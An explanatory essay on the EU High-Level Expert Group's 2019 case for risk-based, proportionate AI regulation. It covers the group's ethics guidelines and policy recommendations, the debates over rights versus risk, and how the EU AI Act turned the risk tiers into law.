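# The EU High-Level Expert Group's case for risk-based, proportionate AI regulation

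## What did the expert group propose in 2019?

Risk-based regulation applies stricter rules to products and activities that create greater risks. The European Union (EU) regulates artificial intelligence (AI) this way. Its AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses, attaches heavy conditions to others, and places few or no requirements on the rest. A group of outside experts had recommended this approach five years earlier. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018, and the group published its two main documents in April and June 2019. The first was a voluntary code of ethics for organisations that build or use AI. In the second, the group advised EU institutions and national governments on policy. It argued that the law should be stricter where risks are greater, and it asked lawmakers to consider compulsory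 checks on AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

### Who the experts were and what the Commission asked of them

In April 2018, the Commission adopted an AI strategy that aimed for more investment in AI, preparation for the social and economic changes AI would bring, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. It asked the expert group to write ethics guidelines and policy and investment recommendations. Smuha (2019) gives a detailed inside account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She coordinated the group at the Commission, so she knew its work closely but also had some reason to defend it.

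The Commission chose 52 members from 28 countries, 44% of them women. The members included academics in law, philosophy, computer science and engineering, as well as people from companies, consumer organisations, other non-governmental organisations and trade unions. Companies had seats partly because they would have to put any voluntary guidelines into practice.

The group published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019 for "AI practitioners", meaning people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI, other than consumers and end users. Its second document, the *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* of 26 June 2019, was for EU institutions and member states. Neither document was legally binding. Smuha points out that such expert groups have no power to make law, and *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act describes the principles in the Guidelines as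 "non-binding". A company could follow the Guidelines or ignore them, so long as it obeyed existing law. But the Commission, the EU's legislators and national governments could turn a recommendation into law, which companies would then have to follow.

The group had six months to draft the Guidelines and three more to revise them, with the second document due before the summer. Members met nine times in person before they finished the Guidelines, and some criticised the timetable. More than 500 people commented on the draft of 18 December 2018 during a six-week consultation.

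Under its rules of procedure, the group adopted texts by consensus and voted only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent. According to Smuha, every member signed the Guidelines. In doing so they accepted the text as a whole, but the group noted on the first page that members did not necessarily agree with every statement in it.

### How the Guidelines tied duties to risk

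The group based the Guidelines on the fundamental rights set out in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law. From these rights it drew four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability", which roughly means that people can find out what a system is for and why it produced a given result. It then derived seven requirements for AI systems from the principles. People should be able to make their own choices and oversee the system. The system should be safe and technically robust, respect privacy and use well-managed data, and be transparent. It should treat people fairly, without discrimination and with regard for their diversity, and serve the wellbeing of society and the environment. Finally, someone should be accountable for the system and its results. The Guidelines include a list of questions that practitioners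 can use to check their systems against each requirement. The group called AI "trustworthy" if it is lawful, ethical and robust, but the Guidelines address only the ethical and robust parts.

The seven requirements were meant for AI in general and do not rank systems by danger, though the group accepted that some matter less where a system does not affect individuals, as in parts of industry. The group told practitioners to mitigate risks in proportion to their magnitude. In its view, the safety precautions a system needs depend on the size of the risk, which in turn depends on the system's capabilities. It also said that how much explanation people are owed depends on how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be, and contrasted a poor shopping recommendation with an error by a system that helps decide whether a convicted offender gets parole.

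Human oversight is the requirement for which the group worked out this idea most fully. It described three arrangements:

- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- **Human on the loop:** people can intervene while they design the system, and they monitor it in operation.
- **Human in command:** people oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it at all, or keep the power to override its decisions.

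A bank that screens loan applications with AI can have people oversee the system in three ways, and can combine them. If a clerk has to confirm each refusal, there is a human in the loop. If the system refuses applicants by itself while staff watch the pattern of refusals, there is a human on the loop. If managers can withdraw the system from mortgage lending because they dislike its effect on some neighbourhoods, there is a human in command.

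The group also wrote that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. Under this rule, a system that makes thousands of decisions a second can still be acceptable, but its developer must do more work before releasing it than the developer of a tool whose every suggestion a person reviews.

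Two more terms from the Guidelines, traceability and auditability, recur in the advice to lawmakers. **Traceability** means documenting a system's decisions and the data sets and processes behind them, including how people gathered and labelled the data and which algorithms they used. An investigator can then find out why the system made a mistake. **Auditability** means enabling others to assess the system's algorithms, data and design processes. It does not oblige a company to publish its business model or intellectual property. Traceability helps auditability because auditors need records, but records don't make a system auditable if auditors can't see them. The group wanted independent auditors to be able to examine safety-critical applications and those that affect fundamental rights. For other applications, it thought evaluation by internal and external auditors could add to trust.

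The Guidelines set a limit on proportionality. After commenters on the draft asked what to do when two requirements conflict, the group added a section on trade-offs. Practitioners may balance most interests against one another if they document their reasons, but no benefit can outweigh absolute rights such as human dignity. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the group wrote, the development and use of the system "should not proceed in that form". Unlike proportionate mitigation, this rule requires a developer to stop, however many precautions the project can afford. But the group left it to practitioners to recognise such cases, and someone who has spent two years on a product is not well placed to judge it impartially.

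### What the group asked of lawmakers

The AI HLEG gave governments 33 recommendations in eight chapters. Four chapters cover areas where AI should bring benefits (society at large, the private sector, the public sector, and research), and the other four cover data and infrastructure, skills, governance and regulation, and funding. ALLAI, an organisation whose founders had contributed to the document, referred to more than 100 recommendations in its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, probably because the 33 break down into numbered sub-points such as 26.4 and 27.1.

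The expert group makes its case for a risk-based approach in the chapter on governance and regulation. At the time, Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* identified the two main ideas as governance according to risk and a comprehensive mapping of EU laws already relevant to AI.

The group wrote that the character, intensity and timing of regulatory intervention should depend on the type of risk an AI system creates. It defined risk broadly, as adverse impacts of all kinds on individuals or society. The higher the impact or probability of a risk, the stronger the regulatory response should be. Under this rule, a rare but catastrophic failure calls for a stronger response, and so does a modest harm that is nearly certain to happen. The group wanted regulators to distinguish several classes of risk, but it did not draw up the classes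 or say how to weigh a large improbable harm against a small probable one. It also did not say how to measure a harm to society, such as damage to public debate, against a harm to an individual, such as a lost job offer.

Where AI creates "unacceptable" risks or threatens substantial harm, the group wanted regulators to follow the precautionary principle instead of scaling their response to the risk. Under that principle, serious possible harm can justify action before the evidence is conclusive. The harms it had in mind included threats to health, the environment and the democratic process. It wanted the community at large, rather than experts (including itself), to decide which risks are unacceptable. That decision should come from open and accountable democratic deliberation, within the EU's legal framework and its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

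The group also warned against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation" and thought that, where technology changes quickly, lawmakers should often prefer principles, backed by monitoring and enforcement. A principle-based rule might require a developer to keep a medical system's error rate acceptably low and show how it has done so, while a prescriptive rule would name the test and the software. Prescriptive rules are easier to obey and enforce, but they become outdated sooner when technology changes.

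DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, praised the group's principle-based approach built on "proportionality and risk" and on existing law, though it disagreed with some other recommendations. Its British counterpart, techUK, complained in *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that the group first warned against prescriptive regulation and then called for new regulation and oversight mechanisms. The complaint confuses making a duty compulsory with prescribing how companies fulfil it. A legislature can do the first without the second, and the group wanted something of that kind for high-impact systems.

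The group asked the EU to review existing law systematically before writing new rules. The review would cover fields such as consumer protection, data protection and non-discrimination, and would check whether AI undermines the law's aims and whether authorities can still enforce it. New rules would then fill the gaps.

The most consequential passage concerns AI systems that private organisations deploy and that could have a significant impact on human lives. The group gave interference with fundamental rights as an example, and it included safety-critical applications. For these systems it asked lawmakers to consider:

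- a compulsory assessment of whether the system is trustworthy, including its effect on fundamental rights, with consultation of the people and authorities concerned;
- requirements of traceability and auditability, which would turn two ideas from the voluntary Guidelines into law;
- ex-ante oversight, meaning checks before anyone sells or uses the system;
- a duty to build in procedures for effective redress when the system makes a mistake or infringes someone's rights.

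The duties cover a system's whole life and include an assessment, an advance check, record-keeping while the system runs, access for auditors, and remedies for people it harms. The group did not specify in this passage who would carry out the advance check. A public authority, an independent testing company or the developer's own staff could do it, but the cost and credibility of the check would vary greatly between them.

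The group asked lawmakers to consider a mandatory obligation to assess such systems, but did not tell them to create one. techUK left out the word "consider" when it wrote that the group suggested "a mandatory obligation". Smuha describes the passage more exactly, as putting forward the need to consider such obligations.

techUK also argued that the group had overlooked existing law, since private companies already may not deploy AI that harms people's human rights. The objection has some force against duties that merely repeat others. It has less against this one. A company can be forbidden to discriminate and still not know that its recruitment software does so, and an assessment is a way of finding out. The association was on firmer ground about timing. The group had wanted to try out its list of questions on real cases before publishing the Guidelines, but the deadline made that impossible.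 It started the trial on the same day as it published the Recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019) reported. So it was advising lawmakers to consider making requirements compulsory before it had any results on how they worked in practice.

### The dispute over red lines

Some members had wanted the group to name uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, wrote in "Ethics Washing Made in Europe" (*Der Tagesspiegel*, April 2019) that the group had asked him and a colleague from industry to work out "red lines", or non-negotiable limits. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control. By his account, the chair asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could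 be removed, and then industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive document insisted on dropping the phrase "red lines". The published Guidelines used the phrase "critical concerns" instead.

Metzinger made a wider charge of ethics washing. He believed that companies cultivate ethical debate to buy time, distract the public and delay effective regulation. He thought the group had far too few ethicists and too many people from industry. He called the Guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best document of its kind in the world.

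Smuha discusses the charge of ethics washing without naming Metzinger. She reports that commenters on the draft had already complained that it confused ethics with law, and that the group set up a small legal task force to remove the confusion. The final text says that the Guidelines do not aim to replace or deter regulation. She thinks it is misplaced to blame the group for writing non-binding guidelines, since the Commission had asked for them, and she points out that the same experts later recommended exploring binding rules. This is a good answer to the accusation that the group's work was a substitute for law, but it does not address Metzinger's more specific complaint that members with a commercial interest had prohibitions taken out.

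She comes closer when she writes that opinion on the most controversial points often did not divide along stakeholder lines. Her examples are whether to mention the risks of a future AI with general, human-like abilities, and whether to include a principle of doing good. She does not mention the red lines, so her account and Metzinger's can both be true. The consensus rule also gave any determined minority considerable power over wording. She presents the rule as a protection because it stopped any stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others, but it would also have let a few members delay a list of bans that most of the group supported.

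Two months after the Guidelines, the group's Recommendations were blunter about two of the critical concerns. They called for a ban on AI-enabled scoring of individuals on a mass scale, and asked governments to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance, a narrower request than a ban on surveillance with AI. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes the group's warning that governments may feel a strong temptation to "secure society" with a pervasive AI surveillance system, and that this would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels". The headline of Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts* presents both positions as bans, though the article correctly reports that the experts wanted to ban mass scoring and limit mass surveillance. The article counts both among the document's relatively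 few concrete proposals.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, had a representative in the group, Fanny Hidvegi. Its *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* still credited the group with some progress but found that the Recommendations fell short of what enforcing human rights would take. Half a year later, the legal scholar Michael Veale made a broader criticism in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), faulting the group for overlooking the power that comes with control of the infrastructure of the information economy. A rule applied to one AI system at a time can miss that power, because it belongs to the company that owns the data and the computers, whichever system the company runs on them.

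Even the scoring ban was limited in scope. The group tied it to the Guidelines' discussion of citizen scoring, where it worried mainly about public authorities or private companies scoring people's general moral character on a large scale. It accepted that schools and driving-licence authorities already score people for limited purposes. For those cases, it asked for a transparent procedure that explained how the scoring works and its purpose, and for ways to challenge a score.

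## Why should the strictness of rules depend on risk?

The AI HLEG spread its reasons for tying strictness to risk over two documents and left some of them unstated. Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. How dangerous an AI system is depends largely on what people use it for.
2. Rules have costs, so lawmakers should go no further than their aim requires.
3. Lawmakers can rank uses of AI by the probability and severity of the harm they might do.
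4. Nobody can repair some serious harms afterwards, so where a use threatens such harm, someone has to check the system first.
5. Many AI systems are opaque, and an outsider can check an opaque system only if the people who build and run it keep records.

If all five hold, lawmakers should leave most uses of AI largely alone and require advance checks, traceability and auditability for uses that could do great harm.

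The group came closest to stating the third premise when it wrote that the regulatory response should grow with the impact or probability of a risk. Its contrast between shopping and parole implies the first, although it also said that risk depends on a system's capabilities. Its warning against needlessly prescriptive rules makes little sense without the second premise, that rules have costs. It explained how records help auditors, which is a weaker claim than the fifth premise. The group did not state the fourth premise, but it is the most natural reason for wanting checks before deployment.

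### Uses and costs

The same statistical methods can rank shoes for a customer and prisoners for a parole board, but only the parole ranking can keep someone in prison. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) therefore advises policymakers to base a law's scope on the risks they want to reduce before they consider what counts as AI.

But a use that looks harmless can still do damage. Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published a few months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, gives the example of software that guesses people's gender from their faces. Such software regularly misclassifies trans and gender non-conforming people, even though many consider the technology trivial. The example is consistent with the first premise, since the harm comes from a use. But it makes the third premise harder to apply, because whoever ranks the uses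 has to notice the damage beforehand. The first premise also suits a parole tool better than a model that buyers can put to thousands of uses its developer never considered.

Few people would want the maker of a spam filter to pay for the kind of audit a parole system needs. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* lists lighter burdens on low-risk activities among the effects of a risk-based approach. EU lawmakers later gave a similar reason in Recital 26 of the AI Act, which presents the risk-based approach as the way to make binding rules "proportionate and effective" (quoted in Ebers, 2024, *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*).

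But proportionality limits how regulators pursue an aim without determining which aim they should choose. De Gregorio and Dunn (2022), in *The European risk-based approaches*, distinguish four possible aims: to eliminate all risk, to reduce it to an acceptable level, to reduce it until the costs become unbearable, or to strike a proportionate balance between risks and the costs of regulation. A very strict rule can be proportionate if the aim is to eliminate all risk, but excessive if the aim is to strike that balance. De Gregorio and Dunn think the EU's digital laws seek the balance, through "optimal" precautions that do not constrain companies too much, whereas a more cautious legislator would demand maximum precautions. Someone can therefore accept that a law should go no further than its aim requires, and still reject the EU's approach because they think its aim is too modest.

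### Shopping and parole, with numbers

Almost everyone agrees that an error in a parole decision is worse than a poor shopping recommendation, but it is surprisingly hard to show this with a calculation. The figures below are invented.

| One year of operation (invented figures) | Shopping recommendations | Parole assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 30% | 5% |
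| Wrong decisions | 300,000 | 50 |
| Severity of one wrong decision | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total harm | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Average harm per decision | 0.3 | 50 |

Shopping errors are more probable and far more numerous, so the shop is the greater danger if the severity row is left out. If a parole error counts as 1,000 times as bad as a poor recommendation, the shop still does six times as much total harm, but the parole system is about 167 times as dangerous for the average person exposed to a decision. Parole does more total harm only if an error is more than 6,000 times as bad, but it does more harm per person if an error is more than six times as bad. The ranking therefore depends on how severe an error is judged to be and whether harm is counted per person or across society.

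Even an estimate of severity based on facts such as lost time depends on a judgment about what matters. Suppose a poor recommendation wastes a minute and a wrongful refusal of parole keeps someone in prison for another year, or 525,600 minutes. Parole errors then add up to about 26 million lost minutes and shopping errors to 300,000. This gives the expected ranking, but only if we assume that lost time is what matters and that a minute in a cell is no worse than a minute spent looking at unwanted products.

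The difficulty remains even within a single system. A parole system can err by refusing to release someone who would have done no harm, or by releasing someone who goes on to commit a serious crime. Suppose a cautious setting produces 40 errors of the first kind and 10 of the second, and a lenient setting produces 10 and 25. The lenient setting makes fewer errors in total, 35 against 50, but it is worse if a wrongful release is more than twice as bad as a wrongful refusal. An engineer can measure how many errors of each kind a setting produces, but not how much worse one kind is than the other.

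Lawmakers can often manage without exact weights because they only need to sort uses into a few classes, and at the extremes almost any sensible weighting gives the same result. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels* lists personalised product suggestions, spam filters and computer games as applications without particular risks, and the German regulator could classify the suggestions this way without counting bad recommendations. Between the extremes, the result depends on the weights. It is much less obvious, for example, whether software that grades exams is more dangerous than software that refuses loans.

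### Can anyone measure harm to a right?

Most EU risk regulation developed to address physical dangers such as pollution and unsafe food. Toxicologists can at least try to estimate how many people a given dose will make ill. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023), in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, argue that the proposal for the AI Act departed from this model because it dealt with threats of human rights violations, which are difficult to quantify, rather than scientifically measurable threats of physical harm. They also found that the Commission disregarded evidence from its own public consultations on several points, including whether one law for all sectors suited AI better than separate laws for each. If they are right, the second premise is somewhat weaker too, because a legislator who says that a rule goes no further than necessary ought to know how large the problem is.

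In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) argue that risks to rights are hard to score because the rights themselves are ambiguous. Before scoring a risk to equality, someone has to decide what equality means in that setting, which metric represents it, how to add up harms to different people, how to weigh equality against other values, and how much remaining risk is acceptable. Reasonable people will make these choices differently, and each choice can change the score.

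A well-known case from American healthcare shows how much the choice of metric can matter. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) describes a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. Hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to pick high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers had used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than care for white patients, partly because of unequal access. The algorithm therefore rated Black patients as healthier than they were, and it reduced the number selected for extra care by more than half.

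This case counts against the strongest version of the objection, since the researchers measured a harm to equality well. But they could do so only after deciding that people with equal need should have equal access to the programme. Someone who thought the programme existed to save money might have found nothing wrong with the algorithm. So some harms to rights can be measured once someone has made a moral choice about what to measure. Kaminski worries that risk regulation can present such choices as technical, which would leave them to engineers and standards committees when they belong in public debate.

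The group's call for democratic deliberation is part of an answer, but it covered only unacceptable risks. Lawmakers also have to compare lesser risks, such as those of exam grading and lending, and people who disagree about their severity need a procedure just as much. The choice of procedure matters more as EU law relies less on measurement. In *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (2026), Vargas and De Gregorio describe a shift in European digital policy from judging risk by scientific evidence towards judging it by constitutional values, such as fundamental rights and democracy.

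### Checking before the harm

Money can compensate someone for a lost parcel but cannot give back a year in prison, which is the simplest reason to check a parole system before anyone uses it. Kaminski gives further reasons, several of which apply even to harms that money could repair. A victim who sues has to show what caused the harm, which is difficult when the system is opaque. The programmer may not have been able to foresee the harm. Expert witnesses are expensive. Some harms come to light late, or are too small for any one person to take to court although they add up across a population. Checking in advance avoids many of these obstacles and can change the design for everyone at once.

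So the case for early checks is stronger than the fourth premise suggests, but it is not conclusive, because delay can also do irreparable harm. If a parole system would make fewer mistakes than an overworked board, each month of testing keeps some people in prison whom the system would have helped to release. An advance check also cannot show what happens when a court starts to use the system in a new way, so Access Now wanted independent experts and regulators to repeat their assessments while a system is in use.

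The fifth premise is too strong, because records are necessary for individual redress but not for every check. Testers can send a system thousands of made-up applications and compare the answers without seeing any internal documents. Kaminski cites German reporters who uncovered problems in a start-up's recruitment software by running their own experiments. Such tests are good at finding patterns, but they are of little help to a prisoner who wants to know why a system advised against his release last March. To explain that, someone must have recorded which version of the system was running, what data it received and what it recommended.

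Kaminski also sees redress as one of the main gaps in risk regulation, which tries to reduce the total effect a system will have on groups of people and typically does not compensate those it has already harmed. When victims win liability cases, companies learn what their mistakes cost, and the lighter forms of risk regulation lack this feedback. The group's proposal included redress, so it was wider than the kind of regulation Kaminski criticises, but risk alone doesn't explain why. Redress belongs in the proposal because the person harmed has a claim, whether or not compensation reduces the total harm.

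### Rights or risk

Access Now objects that people's rights hold whatever the level of risk, and that a company should not weigh them against its own interests. A company that wants to sell a product also has a reason to play down its dangers. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi (2024) make a similar case against the finished AI Act. They argue that the EU moved away from the rights-based approach of earlier laws and so weakened the Act's protection of human rights. Hidvegi had sat on the AI HLEG, so the group's own members were divided on this question.

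Malgieri and Santos call the rights-based approach binary and contrast it with one based on the risk of harm. Supporters of the two approaches are partly answering different questions. If recruitment software rejects a woman because of her religion, it has wronged her, and it doesn't matter to her that this happens to only one applicant in 100,000. But the rate matters a great deal to an inspector with a small staff who has to choose which of fifty companies to visit.

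De Gregorio and Dunn, following the legal scholar Claudia Quelle, draw a related distinction between "risk regulation" in the narrow sense, which makes risk the reason for a rule, and "risk-based regulation", which uses risk to decide where to direct enforcement and how much to apply. Someone who believes in rights can accept risk-based regulation without conceding anything. In a statement that Access Now quotes with approval, for example, the EU's data protection authorities insisted that people keep their rights regardless of risk, and accepted a risk-based approach as "a scalable and proportionate approach to compliance".

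Access Now's own proposal also gives risk a role. It wanted a human rights impact assessment for every AI application in every domain, with the burden on the developer or user to show that the system violates no rights. It accepted that some form of risk assessment could then determine the consequences. In practice, then, the disagreement is mostly about which systems must be assessed at all. Access Now feared that a dangerous system wrongly labelled as low-risk would escape oversight. Its remedy would require an assessment for every spam filter, and a defender of the second premise would want to know how short that assessment could be.

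Defenders of a risk-based approach can also point out that the group exempted absolute rights, such as dignity, from the risk scale. Uses that the law prohibits also fall outside it. For much the same reason, Access Now wanted bans on uses it considered incompatible with human rights, such as remote biometric identification. It warned that talk of "risk" encourages people to think safeguards could make such uses acceptable.

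Bans do not cover everything that worries critics. Kaminski objects that risk regulation usually takes a technology's adoption for granted and tries to fix it, when it might be better not to use it. One of her examples, NarxCare, is a program that American doctors and pharmacists use to spot patients at risk of opioid abuse. One study noted that the patients it flags for "doctor-shopping" are often cancer patients who need to see several specialists. The law professor Jennifer Oliva, whom Kaminski cites, found no scientific indication that such prescription monitoring programmes reduce overdose deaths, yet few people seriously call for an end to them. A legislature would be unlikely to ban such a tool as an abhorrent practice. The objection to it is that it may not work, which a regulator who asks only how to make it less biased will never consider.

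The last reply is that rights law itself involves a good deal of weighing. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, legislators may limit most rights if the limit is necessary and proportionate and serves a legitimate aim. This is a fair answer to the slogan that rights are non-negotiable, but a weaker one to Access Now's complaint about companies. A government that limits a right has to justify the limit, and an independent court can reject the justification, whereas a developer can mark a risk to privacy as "medium" in a spreadsheet without justifying it to anyone. None of the replies removes the more careful version of the objection, which is that interested parties should not do the weighing in private.

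Safety regulators combine precaution with proportionality through a rule called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". They forbid intolerable risks, leave trivial ones alone, and require operators to reduce everything in between until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The group's proposal has nearly the same structure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that €50,000 of testing removes 20 of the parole system's 50 errors, and a further €5 million removes one more. ALARP requires the operator to spend the €50,000 but may not require the €5 million. Hardly anyone would object if the errors caused only minor bruises. But if the error that was too expensive to remove keeps a man in prison because of his ethnicity, a defender of rights will say that the expense is no excuse. The two positions are compatible only if ALARP excuses the operator before the regulator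 and the prisoner keeps his claim against the operator.

### Who decides how risky a system is?

Both camps appeal to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law of 2016. Industry representatives described it as risk-based during the negotiations and afterwards. Access Now replies that the GDPR gives people rights over their data and requires organisations to protect those rights, and that only a few of its articles depend on risk. Access Now has the stronger argument about the law's structure, since a person's right to see her data applies even when the data are harmless.

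In practice the GDPR also weighs rights against other interests. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) argues that both the GDPR and the AI Act use rights as tools for managing risk and balancing interests. One provision that fits this reading lets an organisation process personal data for its own "legitimate interests" unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh them. The organisation makes that judgement first. The GDPR, which Access Now holds up as a model, therefore lets companies do some of the weighing that Access Now says they should not do.

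De Gregorio and Dunn compare the GDPR and the AI Act by asking who assesses the risk. They call the GDPR "bottom-up" because it largely leaves organisations to assess the risks of their data processing and choose the precautions. They call the AI Act, which they studied as a proposal, "top-down" because the law itself sets the categories of risk. They place the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, between the two because it sorts services into categories but leaves companies ample room to choose their precautions.

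Under a bottom-up law such as the GDPR, an employer who buys software to sort job applications considers how many people apply, what the software does with their data and what could go wrong, and then decides which safeguards to adopt. The employer knows these facts better than any legislator, but also wants to spend little on safeguards. Under a top-down law, the legislature has already classified recruitment software as risky, and the employer cannot escape that classification by underestimating the risk. Access Now's objection that companies will understate their own risks therefore applies more strongly to the GDPR's method than to a list drawn up by lawmakers. The weakness of a list is that lawmakers have to judge whole categories of use in advance, including systems that nobody has built yet, so a program that sorts applications by date may end up in the same category as one that rejects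 half of them before anyone reads them.

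## How did the EU AI Act turn the proposal into law?

The AI HLEG started piloting its ethics checklist on the day it asked lawmakers to consider compulsory rules, and techUK objected to the timing. techUK thought new regulation would run against the purpose of the Guidelines, which it understood as a flexible and voluntary toolkit. It also wanted the Commission to see the pilot's results first and avoid "premature decisions about oversight mechanisms", and the Commission did wait for the pilot, but not for long.

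### What the pilot found

More than 350 organisations tested the checklist in the second half of 2019 and sent in feedback. The European Commission published the main result in February 2020 in its *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence*, which set out ideas for a law and invited comments. The result was that existing law already reflected a number of the group's seven requirements, but no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight in many economic sectors.

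This partly answers techUK's complaint that the group had overlooked existing law. The pilot found gaps in the law, but it did not show that new duties would fill them at a reasonable cost. The organisations had tried a questionnaire about their own systems, not an advance check by an outsider, so techUK could fairly have asked for a second pilot. The group was also still revising the checklist and planned to finish by June 2020.

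In the White Paper, the Commission proposed compulsory requirements for high-risk AI only. An application would generally have to pass two tests to count as high-risk:

1. It belongs to a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector. The law would list these sectors exhaustively.
2. The particular use is itself likely to create significant risks.

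Hospital software that schedules appointments would pass the first test and fail the second, because a fault in it would not normally do enough harm to justify legislation. Software that diagnoses patients would presumably pass both.

The first test works badly for recruitment because companies in every sector hire people. The Commission therefore made an exception so that AI for recruitment would always count as high-risk, as would remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It suggested a voluntary quality label for all AI that was not high-risk.

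### Who drew the tiers?

The Commission's 2020 proposal had two classes of risk. The pyramid that now illustrates most explanations of the AI Act came later. The expert group had left regulators to define the classes, so it did not draw the pyramid either.

Germany's Data Ethics Commission drew up five risk levels. The federal government had set up the commission in July 2018, with members from science, politics and industry as well as privacy and consumer advocates. Its report is dated 23 October 2019, four months after the group's Recommendations, according to BfDI's *Opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019), a summary on the website of Germany's federal data protection commissioner. The levels ran from zero or negligible potential for harm, through "some", "regular or significant" and "serious" potential, to "untenable". A system's level depended on the likelihood and severity of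 harm. Systems at the lowest level needed no special controls, while those at the highest faced a complete or partial ban.

The Commission knew about this scheme when it wrote the White Paper, where it cited the five levels, a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification system as signs that member states might go separate ways and fragment the EU's internal market. It is less certain whether the Commission also copied the idea. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), writes only that the German scheme "may have inspired" the Commission's pyramid, and notes that the Commission does not credit it directly. But the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act mentions the five levels, and a study commissioned for that assessment reproduces the whole German pyramid, which is good circumstantial evidence of influence. The expert group deserves credit for arguing that the strength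 of regulation should follow risk, but the tiers probably owe more to the German scheme.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliamentary Research Service described four levels of risk in the draft: unacceptable, high, limited, and low or minimal. The tiers were needed because the legal definition of AI was so broad that it covered many harmless programs. As Gil Gasiola explains, the Commission argued in its impact assessment that burdening all of them would be disproportionate.

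The European Parliament and the member states negotiated for three years and kept this structure. They changed the supervisory arrangements, added rules for general-purpose AI models, and let providers argue that a system on the high-risk list did not pose a significant risk. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules were to apply later.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

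Most duties fall on either the provider or the deployer of a system. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses it professionally. For example, a software company that sells a recruitment tool is a provider, and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer.

Article 5 bans certain practices, including some forms of social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and recognising people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bars police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, except for purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack. The Commission had proposed no such bans in the White Paper, where it planned only a public debate on biometric identification. On scoring and surveillance, the final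 Act is closer to the group's Recommendations than the White Paper was.

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. The first is that it is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or toy, and that must be assessed by an outside body. The second is that it has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within each area count, which in education include marking exams but not drawing up school timetables. This adapts the White Paper's test of sector and use. Employment is now an area of its own, so recruitment no longer needs the exception it had in the White Paper.

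Article 50 deals with deception. A provider must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, sound and text so that software can detect them. A deployer who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

All other systems face almost no duties under the Act. While preparing its proposal, the European Commission estimated that these systems would make up 85% of the total, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Article 4 still requires all providers and deployers to take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI.

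The pyramid on the European Commission's *AI Act* page turns these rules into four layers, with the Article 50 duties as the third, "limited risk". Gil Gasiola shows that this is misleading. Risk levels can decide which rules apply only if each system has exactly one level, but Article 50 applies to any system that meets its conditions, including high-risk ones. A chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants is high-risk because it ranks them, and its provider must also tell applicants that they are talking to a machine. Someone who read the pyramid from the top and stopped at the first layer that fitted would miss the duty to tell applicants. The rules for general-purpose models also apply separately from the risk levels. Gasiola adds that a system excused from high-risk status needs its own layer, since its provider still has to document the reasons and register the system.

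His alternative is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, which is more accurate than the pyramid but harder to remember. The pyramid still gives a fair first idea of which systems come with the heaviest duties.

### What became of the group's requests?

The Act covers nearly everything the group asked lawmakers to consider in 2019, but some duties are much narrower than the group suggested or fall on someone else.

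| The group's request | The Act's rule for high-risk systems | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Technical documentation before sale (Article 11) and automatic logs during use (Article 12) | The closest match |
| Auditability | Documentation that lets authorities and official assessors judge compliance (Article 11) | No general access for independent auditors |
| Human oversight (a voluntary requirement in the Guidelines) | A design that allows people to oversee the system in use (Article 14) | Compulsory, but only for high-risk systems |
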